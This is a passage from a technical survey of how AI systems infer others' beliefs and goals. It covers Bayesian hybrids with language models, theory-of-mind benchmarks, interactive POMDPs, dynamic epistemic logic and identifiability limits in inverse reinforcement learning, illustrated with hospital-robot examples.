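Across five benchmarks, AutoToM averaged 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it runs on, and 82.7% when people specified the model of the target by hand. Its advantage over GPT-4o was largest on the long household scenarios of MMToM-QA (75.5% against 44.0%). The advantage was much smaller on the short stories of BigToM, the benchmark that includes Kavya's roses (86.9% against 82.4%), and Gemini 2.0 Pro almost matched AutoToM there by answering directly. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also found that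 AutoToM sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses, misestimates probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, or fails to add a variable that matters.

### Combining a large model with a small specialist

A small fine-tuned model knows how people search the simulated homes but has limited general knowledge, while a large model has the reverse problem. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, combined the two in what they call a scalable Bayesian planner. It keeps BIP-ALM's comparison of hypotheses but calculates the probability of each action as

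P(*a*) ∝ *L*(*a*) × *E*(*a*) / *N*(*a*)

Here *L* is the large model's probability for action *a*, *E* is the fine-tuned small model's probability, and *N* is the small model's probability before fine-tuning. The ratio *E*/*N* measures how much fine-tuning changed the small model's estimate, and the method applies this change to the large model.

Suppose the large model gives Elizabeth a 40% chance of opening the microwave and a 60% chance of walking past. If fine-tuning raised the small model's probability of opening it from 30% to 60%, the ratio for opening is 2 and the ratio for walking past is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a 70% chance that she opens it.

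The table shows the percentage of MMToM-QA questions that people and the different methods answered correctly.

| Who or what answered | Video and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4V (video and text) or GPT-4 (text only), directly | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| o3-mini, directly | – | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, directly | – | 61.5 |
| BIP-ALM, best version | 76.7 | 71.7 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 75.5 | – |
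| Scalable planner with Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 77.8 |

The planner's lead over o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 overstates the benefit of Bayes' rule, because the planner's small model had been trained on data from the same simulator as the test. Jin and colleagues' results without fine-tuning are more informative. BIP-ALM with GPT-J, a model with only 6 billion parameters, scored 61.0% on the text-only questions, well above GPT-4's 48.0%, so the Bayesian structure helped a weak model a great deal. But DeepSeek-R1, a newer model trained to reason before answering, later scored about the same without that structure.

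Fine-tuning also contributed more than model size. Within the Bayesian framework, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.7% after fine-tuning, compared with 69.4% for a 405-billion-parameter model without it. The small model's training carried over to new settings. The full planner scored about 80% in each of five, including a medieval castle and outer space.

All these scores come from models released between 2021 and early 2025. Language models in 2026 are much more capable, so the gap between asking a model directly and using it inside Bayes' rule may now be smaller.

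### Asking the language model directly

The simplest approach is to give a language model the story and ask what the person wants or believes, but this can produce systematic errors. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4V answered 94% of questions correctly when the person's belief was true but only 13% when it was false, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Jin and colleagues concluded that the model failed to distinguish the person's belief from the true state of the world. It also scored 4% on questions where someone opens a container and closes it without taking anything, which they suspect is because it inferred that the person wanted something in the container, when closing it suggests the opposite.

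Prompting techniques improved accuracy on some kinds of question but not others. When Jin and colleagues showed GPT-4 two example questions, its text-only score rose from 48.0% to 66.2%, but it answered none of the questions about closed containers correctly. Another technique, SimToM, first removes everything from the story that the character doesn't know. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on BigToM questions that required inferring a belief from an action. It raised accuracy on false beliefs from 62% to 75%, but reduced accuracy on true beliefs from 63.5% to 25%.

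For this reason it helps to test each story in two versions, one in which the character sees a change and one in which they don't. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) report that on BigToM, GPT-4 answered both versions correctly 97% of the time when the story stated what the character had seen, but 40% of the time when GPT-4 had to work backwards from the character's action. An observer like blue faces the second task in live interaction, without a prepared list of answers.

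*MindZero* (2026) combines direct answers with the Bayesian approach. It trains a vision-language model to output several hypotheses about a person's mental state and the probability of each, without calculating the probabilities by Bayes' rule. This avoids much of the computation but still shows how uncertain the model is.

### Looking for beliefs inside a language model

When a language model answers wrongly about someone's belief, it may have failed to represent the belief, or it may have represented the belief but not used it. Zhu and colleagues investigated this by looking inside Mistral-7B, a small language model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers gave the model each story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains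 almond milk", and recorded the activity of its attention heads, the components that move information between words.

They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a weighted sum of these activity values. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most heads gave no information about whether Noor believed it, but probes on a small group in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

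A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Zhu and colleagues also shifted the activity of these heads in the direction that the probes associated with a character believing a false statement. Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. The share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%, so it got better at telling the two situations apart. Random changes had almost no effect.

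In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same intervention raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both answers correct barely changed, from 37% to 38%. The intervention mostly made this model more inclined to say that the character was mistaken. The Mistral result is therefore better evidence that a model's answers depend on an internal representation of someone else's belief.

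### Assumptions, costs and finding errors

| Approach | What it assumes about the target | What it costs | How to find errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained predictor such as ToMnet | It resembles the agents in the training data | Many recordings for training, but little computation per prediction | Compare predictions with what the target does next |
| Bayes' rule with a language model | It acts sensibly given its goal and beliefs, and the true explanation is among the hypotheses | Repeated use of the language model, about 30 calls per question for AutoToM | Read the hypotheses and their probabilities |
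| A language model answering directly | Nothing explicit, but the answer depends on patterns in its training data | Often a single call | Test paired stories, or probe the model's internal activity |

The Bayesian hybrids make some errors much easier to find. If blue used one, an engineer could read its list of hypotheses and notice that charging was missing. A bad probability is harder to spot. If the language model estimates that red would take the long corridor 90% of the time when the true figure is 10%, nothing in the record shows that the estimate is wrong.

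Probes could help with errors that leave no readable record, but they require access to the observer's internal activity and a set of stories with known answers. Waiting to see whether red stops at the charging station is a simpler check, and it works with any of the approaches as long as the competing explanations predict different behaviour.

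## Beliefs about beliefs when agents model each other

In the examples so far, the target acted without considering the observer. Red turned into the long corridor because it needed to charge, regardless of what blue would do. Now suppose that red knows blue is behind it, and that two robots in the short corridor would get in each other's way. Red might take the long corridor because it expects blue to take the short one. To weigh this explanation, blue has to estimate what red believes about blue. Red's expectation may also depend on what it thinks blue expects of red, and these beliefs about beliefs can continue indefinitely.

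### A POMDP that includes the other agent

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends the POMDP to agents that model each other. An agent in an ordinary POMDP has beliefs about the state of the world and treats other agents as noise in how the world changes. In an interactive POMDP, the agent has beliefs about pairs of a world state and a model of the other agent.

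An observer can model a target very simply, by treating all of the target's actions as equally likely or by assuming their frequencies are fixed and estimating them by counting. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call such models subintentional. An intentional model instead contains the target's belief and a "frame", which is everything else needed to work out what a rational agent would do, such as its rewards, its possible actions and how well it can see. The target's belief can also cover models of the observer, which makes the beliefs nested.

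The framework assumes that agents cannot directly see or change each other's models, so red can influence what blue believes only by doing something that blue can observe. Language-model agents that can read and edit each other's written memories would break both assumptions.

Let *i* be the observer and *j* the target, and suppose that *i* knows *j*'s frame and is only unsure what *j* believes. After acting and receiving an observation, *i* updates its belief as follows:

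*b*ᵢ′(*s*′, *b*ⱼ′) ∝ Σ *b*ᵢ(*s*, *b*ⱼ) × P(*a*ⱼ | *b*ⱼ) × *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) × *O*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ | *s*′, *a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) × *O*ⱼ(*o*ⱼ | *s*′, *a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) × P(*b*ⱼ′ | *b*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ, *o*ⱼ)

The sum runs over the old states *s* and the target's possible old beliefs, actions and observations. From left to right, the first factors represent the observer's old belief, its prediction of what the target would do with belief *b*ⱼ, its prediction of how both agents' actions change the world, and a check against its own observation. The last two factors give the probability that the target observed *o*ⱼ and that this changed its belief to *b*ⱼ′. An ordinary POMDP lacks these two factors because its agent doesn't have to infer what another agent has observed.

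Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that the target always takes one of its best actions. An observer could instead use the Boltzmann policy for P(*a*ⱼ | *b*ⱼ) to allow for mistakes.

If the target also models the observer, the observer can predict the target's action only with a model of the target that contains a model of the observer. This nesting can continue indefinitely, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop it at a finite level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent can also consider level-1 models, and so on. Each level number is one lower than the corresponding order of belief, so a level-1 agent has second-order beliefs.

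### Two agents and a tiger

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. A listener correctly identifies the door the tiger growls behind 85% of the time. Opening a door is worthwhile on average only if the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. In the two-agent version, whenever either agent opens a door, the game again places the tiger behind a random door, so earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. Each agent can also hear a creak when the other opens a door, with 90% accuracy.

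Suppose *i* knows that *j* has no idea where the tiger is. Then *i* can predict that *j* will listen. Both listen, and *i* hears a growl on the left and no creak. The table shows *i*'s belief just before and just after it accounts for its own observation.

| Where the tiger is | What *j* heard | *j*'s probability for "left" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Growl on the left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.72 |
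| Left | Growl on the right | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| Right | Growl on the left | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.02 |
| Right | Growl on the right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.13 |

The first two rows add up to 85%, so *i* is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. The first and third add up to about 75%, which is how sure *i* is that *j* thinks so too. It learned this from the growl it heard, because *j* probably heard whatever made the noise as well.

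This helps *i* predict when *j* will open a door. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that in a three-step game where *i* starts with no information about *j*'s beliefs, *i* can put the chance that *j* will listen again at 97% after hearing one growl and no creak. An agent that treats *j* as noise has to keep its estimate at 80%. The better predictions raise *i*'s expected reward, except in a one-step game, where *i* has no later decision in which to use them.

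### Why the cost grows so quickly with depth

Suppose an observer considers *M* models at each level. A level-1 observer has to solve one planning problem (a POMDP) for each of *M* possible targets. A level-2 observer also considers *M* targets, but to predict each one it has to solve the *M* models of the observer that the target might hold. The number of POMDPs at level *l* is on the order of *M* to the power *l*. With 100 models per level, that is about 100 POMDPs at level 1, 10,000 at level 2 and a million at level 3.

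*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces this computation with an interactive particle filter. Like the particle filters described earlier, it tracks a sample of hypotheses, but it also goes down through the levels and samples the beliefs at each one. This reduces the computation needed to track beliefs, but not the number of possible plans, which is the other reason so much computation is needed.

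Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that their agents, which model others to a finite depth, can fail to predict an opponent that reasons more deeply, so no finite depth is enough against every opponent. An agent without this limit would have to model how the other agent models it, and they compare this self-reference to the one in Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem.

### Inferring what people think of each other's goals

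Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MuMA-ToM*, applied a shallow version of the interactive POMDP to scenes with two people. Their benchmark has 900 multiple-choice questions about 225 interactions in simulated homes, each presented partly in video and partly in text. A third of the questions cover what someone believes about the world, a third cover someone's social goal (whether they are trying to help the other person, hinder them or do neither), and the rest cover what someone believes about the other person's goal.

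In one scene, David puts a book on a desk and Sarah later moves it to the coffee table. She may be hindering him, or she may be trying to help because she thinks he wants it there. Since her action fits both explanations, the researchers fix two of the three mental variables in each question or answer option so that there is a single right answer. For example, they ask what Sarah believes about David's goal if she is trying to help. An observer in real life usually has to infer all three variables together, which is harder.

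Their method, LIMP, is a successor to BIP-ALM. It works in three steps.

1. A vision-language model extracts the actions and speech from the video. GPT-4o combines these with the text and fills in gaps. If the video shows someone grabbing an object that is too small to identify, the text may reveal that it was juice.
2. GPT-4o turns each answer option into a hypothesis *H* made up of a belief about the world, a social goal and a belief about the other person's goal.
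3. GPT-4o estimates how likely each of the person's actions and remarks would be if *H* were true, given everything both people had done and said before. LIMP multiplies these probabilities together and chooses the option with the highest result.

For example, someone who has just put a potato in the fridge and wants to stop a friend from finding it is unlikely to say "I found a potato inside the fridge." Hearing this remark is therefore evidence that the speaker doesn't want to hinder the friend.

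The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Who or what answered | Belief about the world | Social goal | Belief about the other's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| LIMP | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, directly | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| Llava 1.6 34B, directly | 93.6 | 37.2 | 27.5 | 52.8 |
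| GPT-4o, directly | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| BIP-ALM | 41.2 | 34.1 | 30.6 | 33.9 |

The human figures come from 18 people who answered a sample of 90 questions. BIP-ALM did no better than chance. Shi and colleagues attribute this mainly to its lack of variables for social goals and for beliefs about other people's goals. The models that answered directly often could not distinguish deliberate hindering from an attempt to help that failed because of a false belief.

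Poor vision explains little of GPT-4o's low score, since the model reached only 53.2% even when the researchers gave it the correct actions. LIMP scored 55.3% without its third step, comparing hypotheses, so most of the improvement came from that step. Shi and colleagues attribute this to language models being much better at writing a lie for a character who wants to mislead than at recognising that a remark was a lie. Forward prediction is again easier than inverse inference, and LIMP uses forward prediction to make the inference. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better when asked directly.

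LIMP leaves out part of the interactive POMDP. In the full framework, Sarah's actions depend on what she thinks David believes about the world, which is hard to estimate. LIMP instead gives GPT-4o the history of what both people did and said, and relies on it to account for such beliefs. An engineer can therefore see what LIMP inferred about Sarah's view of David's goal, but not about her view of his beliefs about the world. The method also covers only two levels of reasoning.

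### How a mistake at one level causes a mistake at another

The scene with the book also shows what can go wrong when the observer is one of the people involved. Suppose David thinks there is an 80% chance that Sarah wants to help him and a 20% chance that she wants to hinder him. Moving the book to where she believes he wants it fits helping, and moving it away from there fits hindering. Let the probability of a move be 0.9 if it fits her goal and 0.1 if it does not.

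| What David thinks Sarah believes he wants | Probability that she is hindering, after she moves the book to the coffee table |
|---|---|
| The book on the desk (he is certain) | 69% |
| Either, with equal probability | 20% |
| The book on the coffee table (he is certain) | 3% |

If Sarah thinks David wants the book on the coffee table, he should find her move reassuring. But if he wrongly assumes that she knows what he wants, he will probably conclude that she is working against him. His only error is about what she thinks he wants, and it makes him misread her goal.

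The mistake can then mislead Sarah. If David starts hiding his books and she assumes he knows she meant well, she may decide that he is hostile. A later section describes systems that try to correct a person's false belief about the system before this happens.

### Guessing how far another agent reasons

An observer can also be wrong about how many levels the target uses. This happens in a well-known game where everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Random picks average 50, so someone who expects the others to pick at random picks 33.3. Someone who expects everyone else to reason that far picks 22.2, and one more step gives 14.8. Further steps approach 0, the game's only equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own number.

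In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, the winner has to think roughly one step ahead of the others, and thinking further ahead is also a mistake. If everyone else in a large group picks 33.3, 22.2 wins, and a player who picks 0 because it is the equilibrium would lose to anyone who picks 22.

In experiments, most people seem to take only one or two steps of reasoning. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in the 1990s, first guesses clustered around 33 and 22, and few were close to 0. Camerer, Ho and Chong later estimated that an average of about one and a half steps fits behaviour across many games. Guesses usually fall when the same group plays again, so an observer can't treat one early guess as a permanent measure of someone's depth of reasoning. People who pick 33 may also be able to reason further but expect others to stop early.

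At the fork, a robot that misjudges another's reasoning level by one can choose the wrong corridor. Suppose a level-0 robot takes the short corridor without thinking about others. A level-1 robot expects this and takes the long corridor to avoid a jam. A level-2 robot expects others to take the long corridor, so it takes the short one. If blue reasons at level 2 and red at level 0, they meet in the short corridor.

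A wrong guess about another agent's depth of reasoning also leads to wrong inferences about beliefs. If blue assumes that red ignores other robots, it cannot consider that red took the long corridor to keep out of blue's way. It has to explain the turn by a low battery or a blocked corridor, so it gives both more probability than it should. This is the same kind of error as leaving the charger off the list of goals. A later section covers research on when an observer can recover agents' payoffs from play that has already reached an equilibrium.

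### How a false belief about a belief arises without bad reasoning

An observer can be wrong about another agent's beliefs because it missed an event, even if its model is good and it reasons enough. Dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how events change what agents know and believe about each other, makes this easy to see. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) calls it a "quasi standard" for being the most expressive formalism for planning with such beliefs.

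Dynamic epistemic logic represents a situation as a set of possible worlds, together with a record of which worlds each agent considers possible. An agent believes something if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. The logic also records which events each agent considers possible, so agents may disagree about which event took place. Each event has a precondition that must hold for it to happen. Baltag, Moss and Solecki introduced this treatment of events in a 1998 paper.

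Suppose a trolley is blocking the short corridor. The dispatcher privately tells blue, and green notices nothing. Before the message, both robots considered two worlds possible, one where the corridor was blocked and one where it was clear. One possible event is that blue receives the message, which can happen only if the corridor is blocked. The other is that nothing happens, which is possible either way. A step called the product update pairs each old world with each event that could have happened in it, which gives three new worlds.

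| World | Short corridor | Event | Worlds blue considers possible from here | Worlds green considers possible from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | Blocked | Blue is told | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | Blocked | Nothing | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | Clear | Nothing | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |

An agent in one of the new worlds considers another new world possible only if it considered possible both the old world and the event that produced it. In world 1, blue knows that the corridor is blocked. Green considers only worlds 2 and 3 possible. In both, blue doesn't know whether the corridor is blocked, so green wrongly believes that blue doesn't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* says that the agent left out "mistakenly believes everyone's knowledge is unchanged". Green's reasoning is sound, and its belief about blue was true until the message arrived.

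Now blue takes the long corridor. Green has ruled out that blue knows about the trolley, so it may conclude that blue is going to charge, and may drive into the short corridor itself. In the afternoon, green misses a real warning because it doesn't recognize that blue knows about the trolley. Blue made the opposite mistake in the morning, when it credited red with a belief that red did not have.

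Green would have done better to consider it possible that blue had received a message. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* gives an example of this kind of uncertainty. Bob leaves his card face down on a table while he is out of the room. When he comes back, he does not know whether Ann has looked at it, so he is unsure what she knows but has no false belief about it.

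A private message can also leave an agent with a false belief that is hard to correct. Suppose green later learns that blue knew about the trolley all along. That is true only in world 1, which green had already excluded, so the simple update leaves green with no possible worlds. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates* deals with this problem of revising a belief after an action reveals that it was false. In *Logics for Epistemic Actions*, Baltag, Moss and Solecki (2022) proved that a language for private announcements can express more than a language for public ones, so private messages need separate treatment.

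Researchers have begun to use the same updates to check language models. *DEL-ToM* (2025) treats each sentence of a story as an event and computes what every character believes after it. In one story, John puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and Mary moves it to the table. Mary then correctly believes that John thinks the chocolate is in the drawer. If John had watched through a window without her noticing, she would have formed the same belief by the same reasoning, but it would have been false.

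### Mutual and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. Common knowledge also requires that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the dispatcher tells blue and green about the trolley in separate private messages, the obstruction becomes mutual knowledge, but each robot may still believe the other doesn't know about it. If the dispatcher announces it on a channel that all the robots know they share and always receive, it becomes common knowledge.

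An announcement can help people work out something new even when they already know what it says. In a classic puzzle, two children have mud on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so both know that at least one of them is muddy. Their father says this aloud, then asks whether either child knows if their own face is muddy. Both say no. Each can then reason, "If my face were clean, the other child would have seen that and known that theirs was muddy. They didn't know, so mine must be muddy too."

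Before the father announced that someone was muddy, the children could not reason this way. Each child thought they might be clean, in which case the other child would see no mud and might not know that anyone was muddy. The announcement ruled this out, so each child could learn something from the other's failure to answer. An observer that mistakes mutual knowledge for common knowledge would draw the same conclusion from silence, even though the silence doesn't support it.

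### When deeper reasoning reduces cooperation

Common knowledge can also make agents worse off. Suppose two players play exactly ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, the first player's listed first.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

By the backward reasoning described earlier, players who expect defection in round 10 have no reason to cooperate in round 9, and the same applies to each round before that. With enough levels of knowledge about each other, both players defect from the start and earn 10 each, when they could have earned 30 each.

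This unraveling stops partway if the players reason only to a limited depth. Suppose a level-0 player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for the rest of the game. A level-1 player gives the best reply, which is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last. A level-2 player expects this and defects one round earlier, and each further level moves the first defection one round earlier again. If both players reason at level *k*, they cooperate for 10 − *k* rounds and earn 30 − 2*k* points each, so every extra level lowers each player's score by 2 points.

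Each player still has a reason to go one level deeper than the other. A level-1 player earns 32 against a level-0 player, who earns 27. If both try to gain this advantage, both end up with less.

The result depends on what level-0 players do. If they always defect, there is no cooperation for deeper reasoning to undermine. Players also can't reason backward from the last round if nobody knows which round that is. Even when they can, people often stop well before the argument's conclusion. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game. By backward reasoning, the first player should take the larger share immediately. In experiments, relatively few people do, and players earn more as a result.

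In the ten-round game, false beliefs about the other player can prolong cooperation. Two level-1 players each wrongly assume that the other is a level-0 player who would cooperate to the end, and they earn 28 each. If each learned that the other planned to defect in round 10, both would defect from round 9 and earn 26 each.

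## When behaviour is enough to reveal goals and beliefs

Blue had seen red turn only once at the fork. After following red for a year, blue would know how often red takes each corridor at every battery level, but it might still not know why. A target's goals and beliefs are identifiable if unlimited observation of its behaviour would leave only one explanation. If they are not identifiable, more of the same data won't help, and the observer needs a different kind of evidence or an extra assumption.

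Most of what researchers know about when behaviour reveals goals and beliefs comes from inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its reward, and a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the agent's behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the field alongside a branch of economics that independently developed much the same mathematics. In the largest application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

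### Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

Suppose blue knows everything about red except its reward function. Red's beliefs about the hospital are correct, and blue knows how reliably red picks the best action. Blue also knows red's discount factor *γ*, a number below 1 by which red multiplies the value of a reward for each step it has to wait. (Economists usually write *β*, which here already stands for how reliably the target chooses.)

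Even then, blue cannot work out the reward function *R*. Let *h* be any function that gives a number for each state. The altered reward

*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *h*(*s*′) *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) − *h*(*s*)

leads to exactly the same behaviour. The sum runs over the possible next states *s*′, and *T* is the probability of each, as before. Under *R*′, red gets a bonus of *γh*(*s*′) for moving to *s*′ and pays *h*(*s*′) when it acts there one step later. Discounting reduces that later payment to *γh*(*s*′), so the two cancel. Over a whole trip, all that remains is −*h* of the starting state, which is the same whichever route red takes.

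For example, suppose red earns 10 for the step that takes it into the ward, and *γ* is 0.9. The short corridor takes one step and the long one takes two. Let *h* be 20 at the charging station and zero everywhere else. The table gives the total reward for each route.

| Route | True reward *R* | Altered reward *R*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 10 | 10 |
| Long corridor, past the charger | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 18 + 0.9 × (10 − 20) = 9 |
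| Long corridor, after builders reroute it through a lobby | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 18 + 0.9 × 10 = 27 |

In the old building, both rewards make red prefer the short corridor by one point. In the new building, *R*′ still gives red 18 points for turning into the long corridor, but red no longer passes the place where it used to lose them. If blue had inferred *R*′, it would wrongly expect red to take the long corridor.

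Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much of the reward function behaviour leaves undetermined. They assume the target chooses by a version of the Boltzmann rule. The observer can assign any value to the future reward the target expects from each state, and exactly one reward function will fit both those values and the behaviour. That leaves one free number per state. With 10 states and 3 actions, the reward function has 30 numbers. The target's policy provides only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 10 stay undetermined.

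The observer therefore cannot tell how much of an action's value to the target is immediate reward and how much is reward the target expects later. Rawat and Rust point out an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the target takes it. This reward always fits the target's behaviour perfectly, but it would mean that red has no destination and turns into corridors only because it likes doing so.

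According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. If the target agent is Boltzmann-rational, every reward function that fits its behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order. If it always acts optimally, its behaviour reveals the best policies but usually not how it ranks the others. Neither guarantee holds if the effects of actions change. Two reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can then differ as much as the paper's measure of difference allows.

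Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated four-legged ant. The ant learned to walk from demonstrations and then lost the use of two legs. One method failed completely because the reward it had learned still reflected the ant's original dynamics. With a second method, which learned *h* separately and left it out of the reward, the ant developed a crawling gait. The proof that this separation works assumes that actions have deterministic effects and that the reward depends only on the state.

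### How beliefs and values trade off

The problem gets worse when the observer doesn't know the target's beliefs either. Suppose there are two closed boxes. Either the left one contains a toy or the right one contains a book, and the other box is empty. Two agents choose which box to open.

| | Probability that the left box is full | Value of the toy | Value of the book | Expected value of opening left | Expected value of opening right |
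|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second agent | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The first agent thinks the toy is more likely to be there, while the second likes toys better. Only the product of probability and value affects the choice, so both behave identically. If they are Boltzmann-rational with *β* = 1, each opens the left box 65% of the time. Any other probability *q* between 0 and 1 would produce the same behaviour if the toy were worth 0.8/*q* and the book 0.2/(1 − *q*).

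To tell the agents apart, an experimenter can put a toy in one box and a book in the other, leave both open so that neither agent is uncertain about what's inside, and let each agent choose. The first agent takes the toy half the time, and the second takes it 77% of the time.

The same trade-off affects any target whose beliefs about the effects of its actions are unknown. Red's belief about the corridor is an example, since believing that it is blocked means expecting to get stuck there. Rawat and Rust's formula gives 321 unknowns for 10 states and 3 actions, compared with the 20 numbers that the policy reveals.

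Economists often avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the target's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate those probabilities from data and infer only the rewards. But if the target is mistaken, this assumption amounts to egocentric projection. Suppose red avoids the short corridor because last week's map shows it as closed. An observer that knows the corridor is open, and assumes red knows it too, has to conclude that red likes the long one.

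### Whether behaviour can separate goals from irrationality

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows how the target turns its beliefs and goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use the term "planner" for the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, including all of the target's biases, limited foresight and false beliefs. The observer has to infer the planner and the reward together, and for every reward function there is some planner that would produce the behaviour.

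Suppose red always drives to the charger when its battery is low. At least four explanations fit.

| What red wants | How red plans |
|---|---|
| To keep its battery charged | Sensibly |
| To run out of power | It always picks the plan that is worst for its goal |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed routine, whatever its goal |
| To do whatever it in fact does at each moment | It takes the most rewarding next step and never looks ahead |

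Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the target's policy in every situation, so watching red in more buildings would not rule out any of these. That makes the problem harder than the ambiguity about *h*.

Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to choose between the explanations in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in a few steps, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Running the planner from the simplest combination of planner and reward that fits the behaviour, on that reward, gives the policy. A few more lines of code turn the policy into "red wants nothing and follows this routine", so this explanation is at most a few lines longer than the simplest one possible. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so the second explanation in the table is about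 as simple as the first.

They also argue, but don't claim to prove, that the explanation people would accept is considerably longer. For a human target, it would have to specify how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures disagree about which choices are irrational, and some people change their minds when they hear an argument. Behaviour alone doesn't settle these details, so the explanation has to include them.

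An assistant that guesses wrongly what someone wants can serve them badly. Its regret is how much less reward its policy earns than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that if the assistant knows nothing about the person's reward function, then for any policy it follows, some reward function would give it at least half of the maximum possible regret. Suppose it has to bring tea or coffee, and one is worth 1 to the person and the other −1. If it always brings tea, its regret may be 2, which is the maximum. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 whichever drink the person wanted, and no other policy has a better worst case.

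Explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. Simplicity priors commonly halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so one that is 10 bits longer is 1,024 times less likely. A preference for simplicity could therefore strongly favour one row of the table. But that row need not be the right one, and whether a goal or its opposite has the shorter program can depend on the programming language.

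Another reply is that Red's complete policy covers a huge number of situations, so the shortest program for the fixed routine may well contain a map, a goal and a search for routes. An observer could then look for the sensible explanation inside the routine. This is plausible for a robot that stores its goal separately, but for a person, someone would still have to decide which part of the program counts as the goal.

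People infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they think a few such assumptions might be enough to infer goals from behaviour. Alanqary and colleagues' bounded planner, for example, assumes that players look only a few steps ahead. Without that assumption, behaviour could not have shown that the player who wasted its only key was planning badly rather than pursuing an unusual goal.

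An observer might also first learn the target's planner from tasks where the target's goals are known, then use that planner to infer its goals on other tasks. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, and according to Skalse and Abate, they ran into significant practical difficulties. The approach also assumes that the target plans the same way on the new tasks. That assumption may be easier to justify for artificial agents. For example, if red and blue run the same navigation software, blue already knows red's planner.

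### How small errors in the assumed model affect the inferred reward

No model of a target's planner will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate work out how accurate the models most often used in inverse reinforcement learning have to be.

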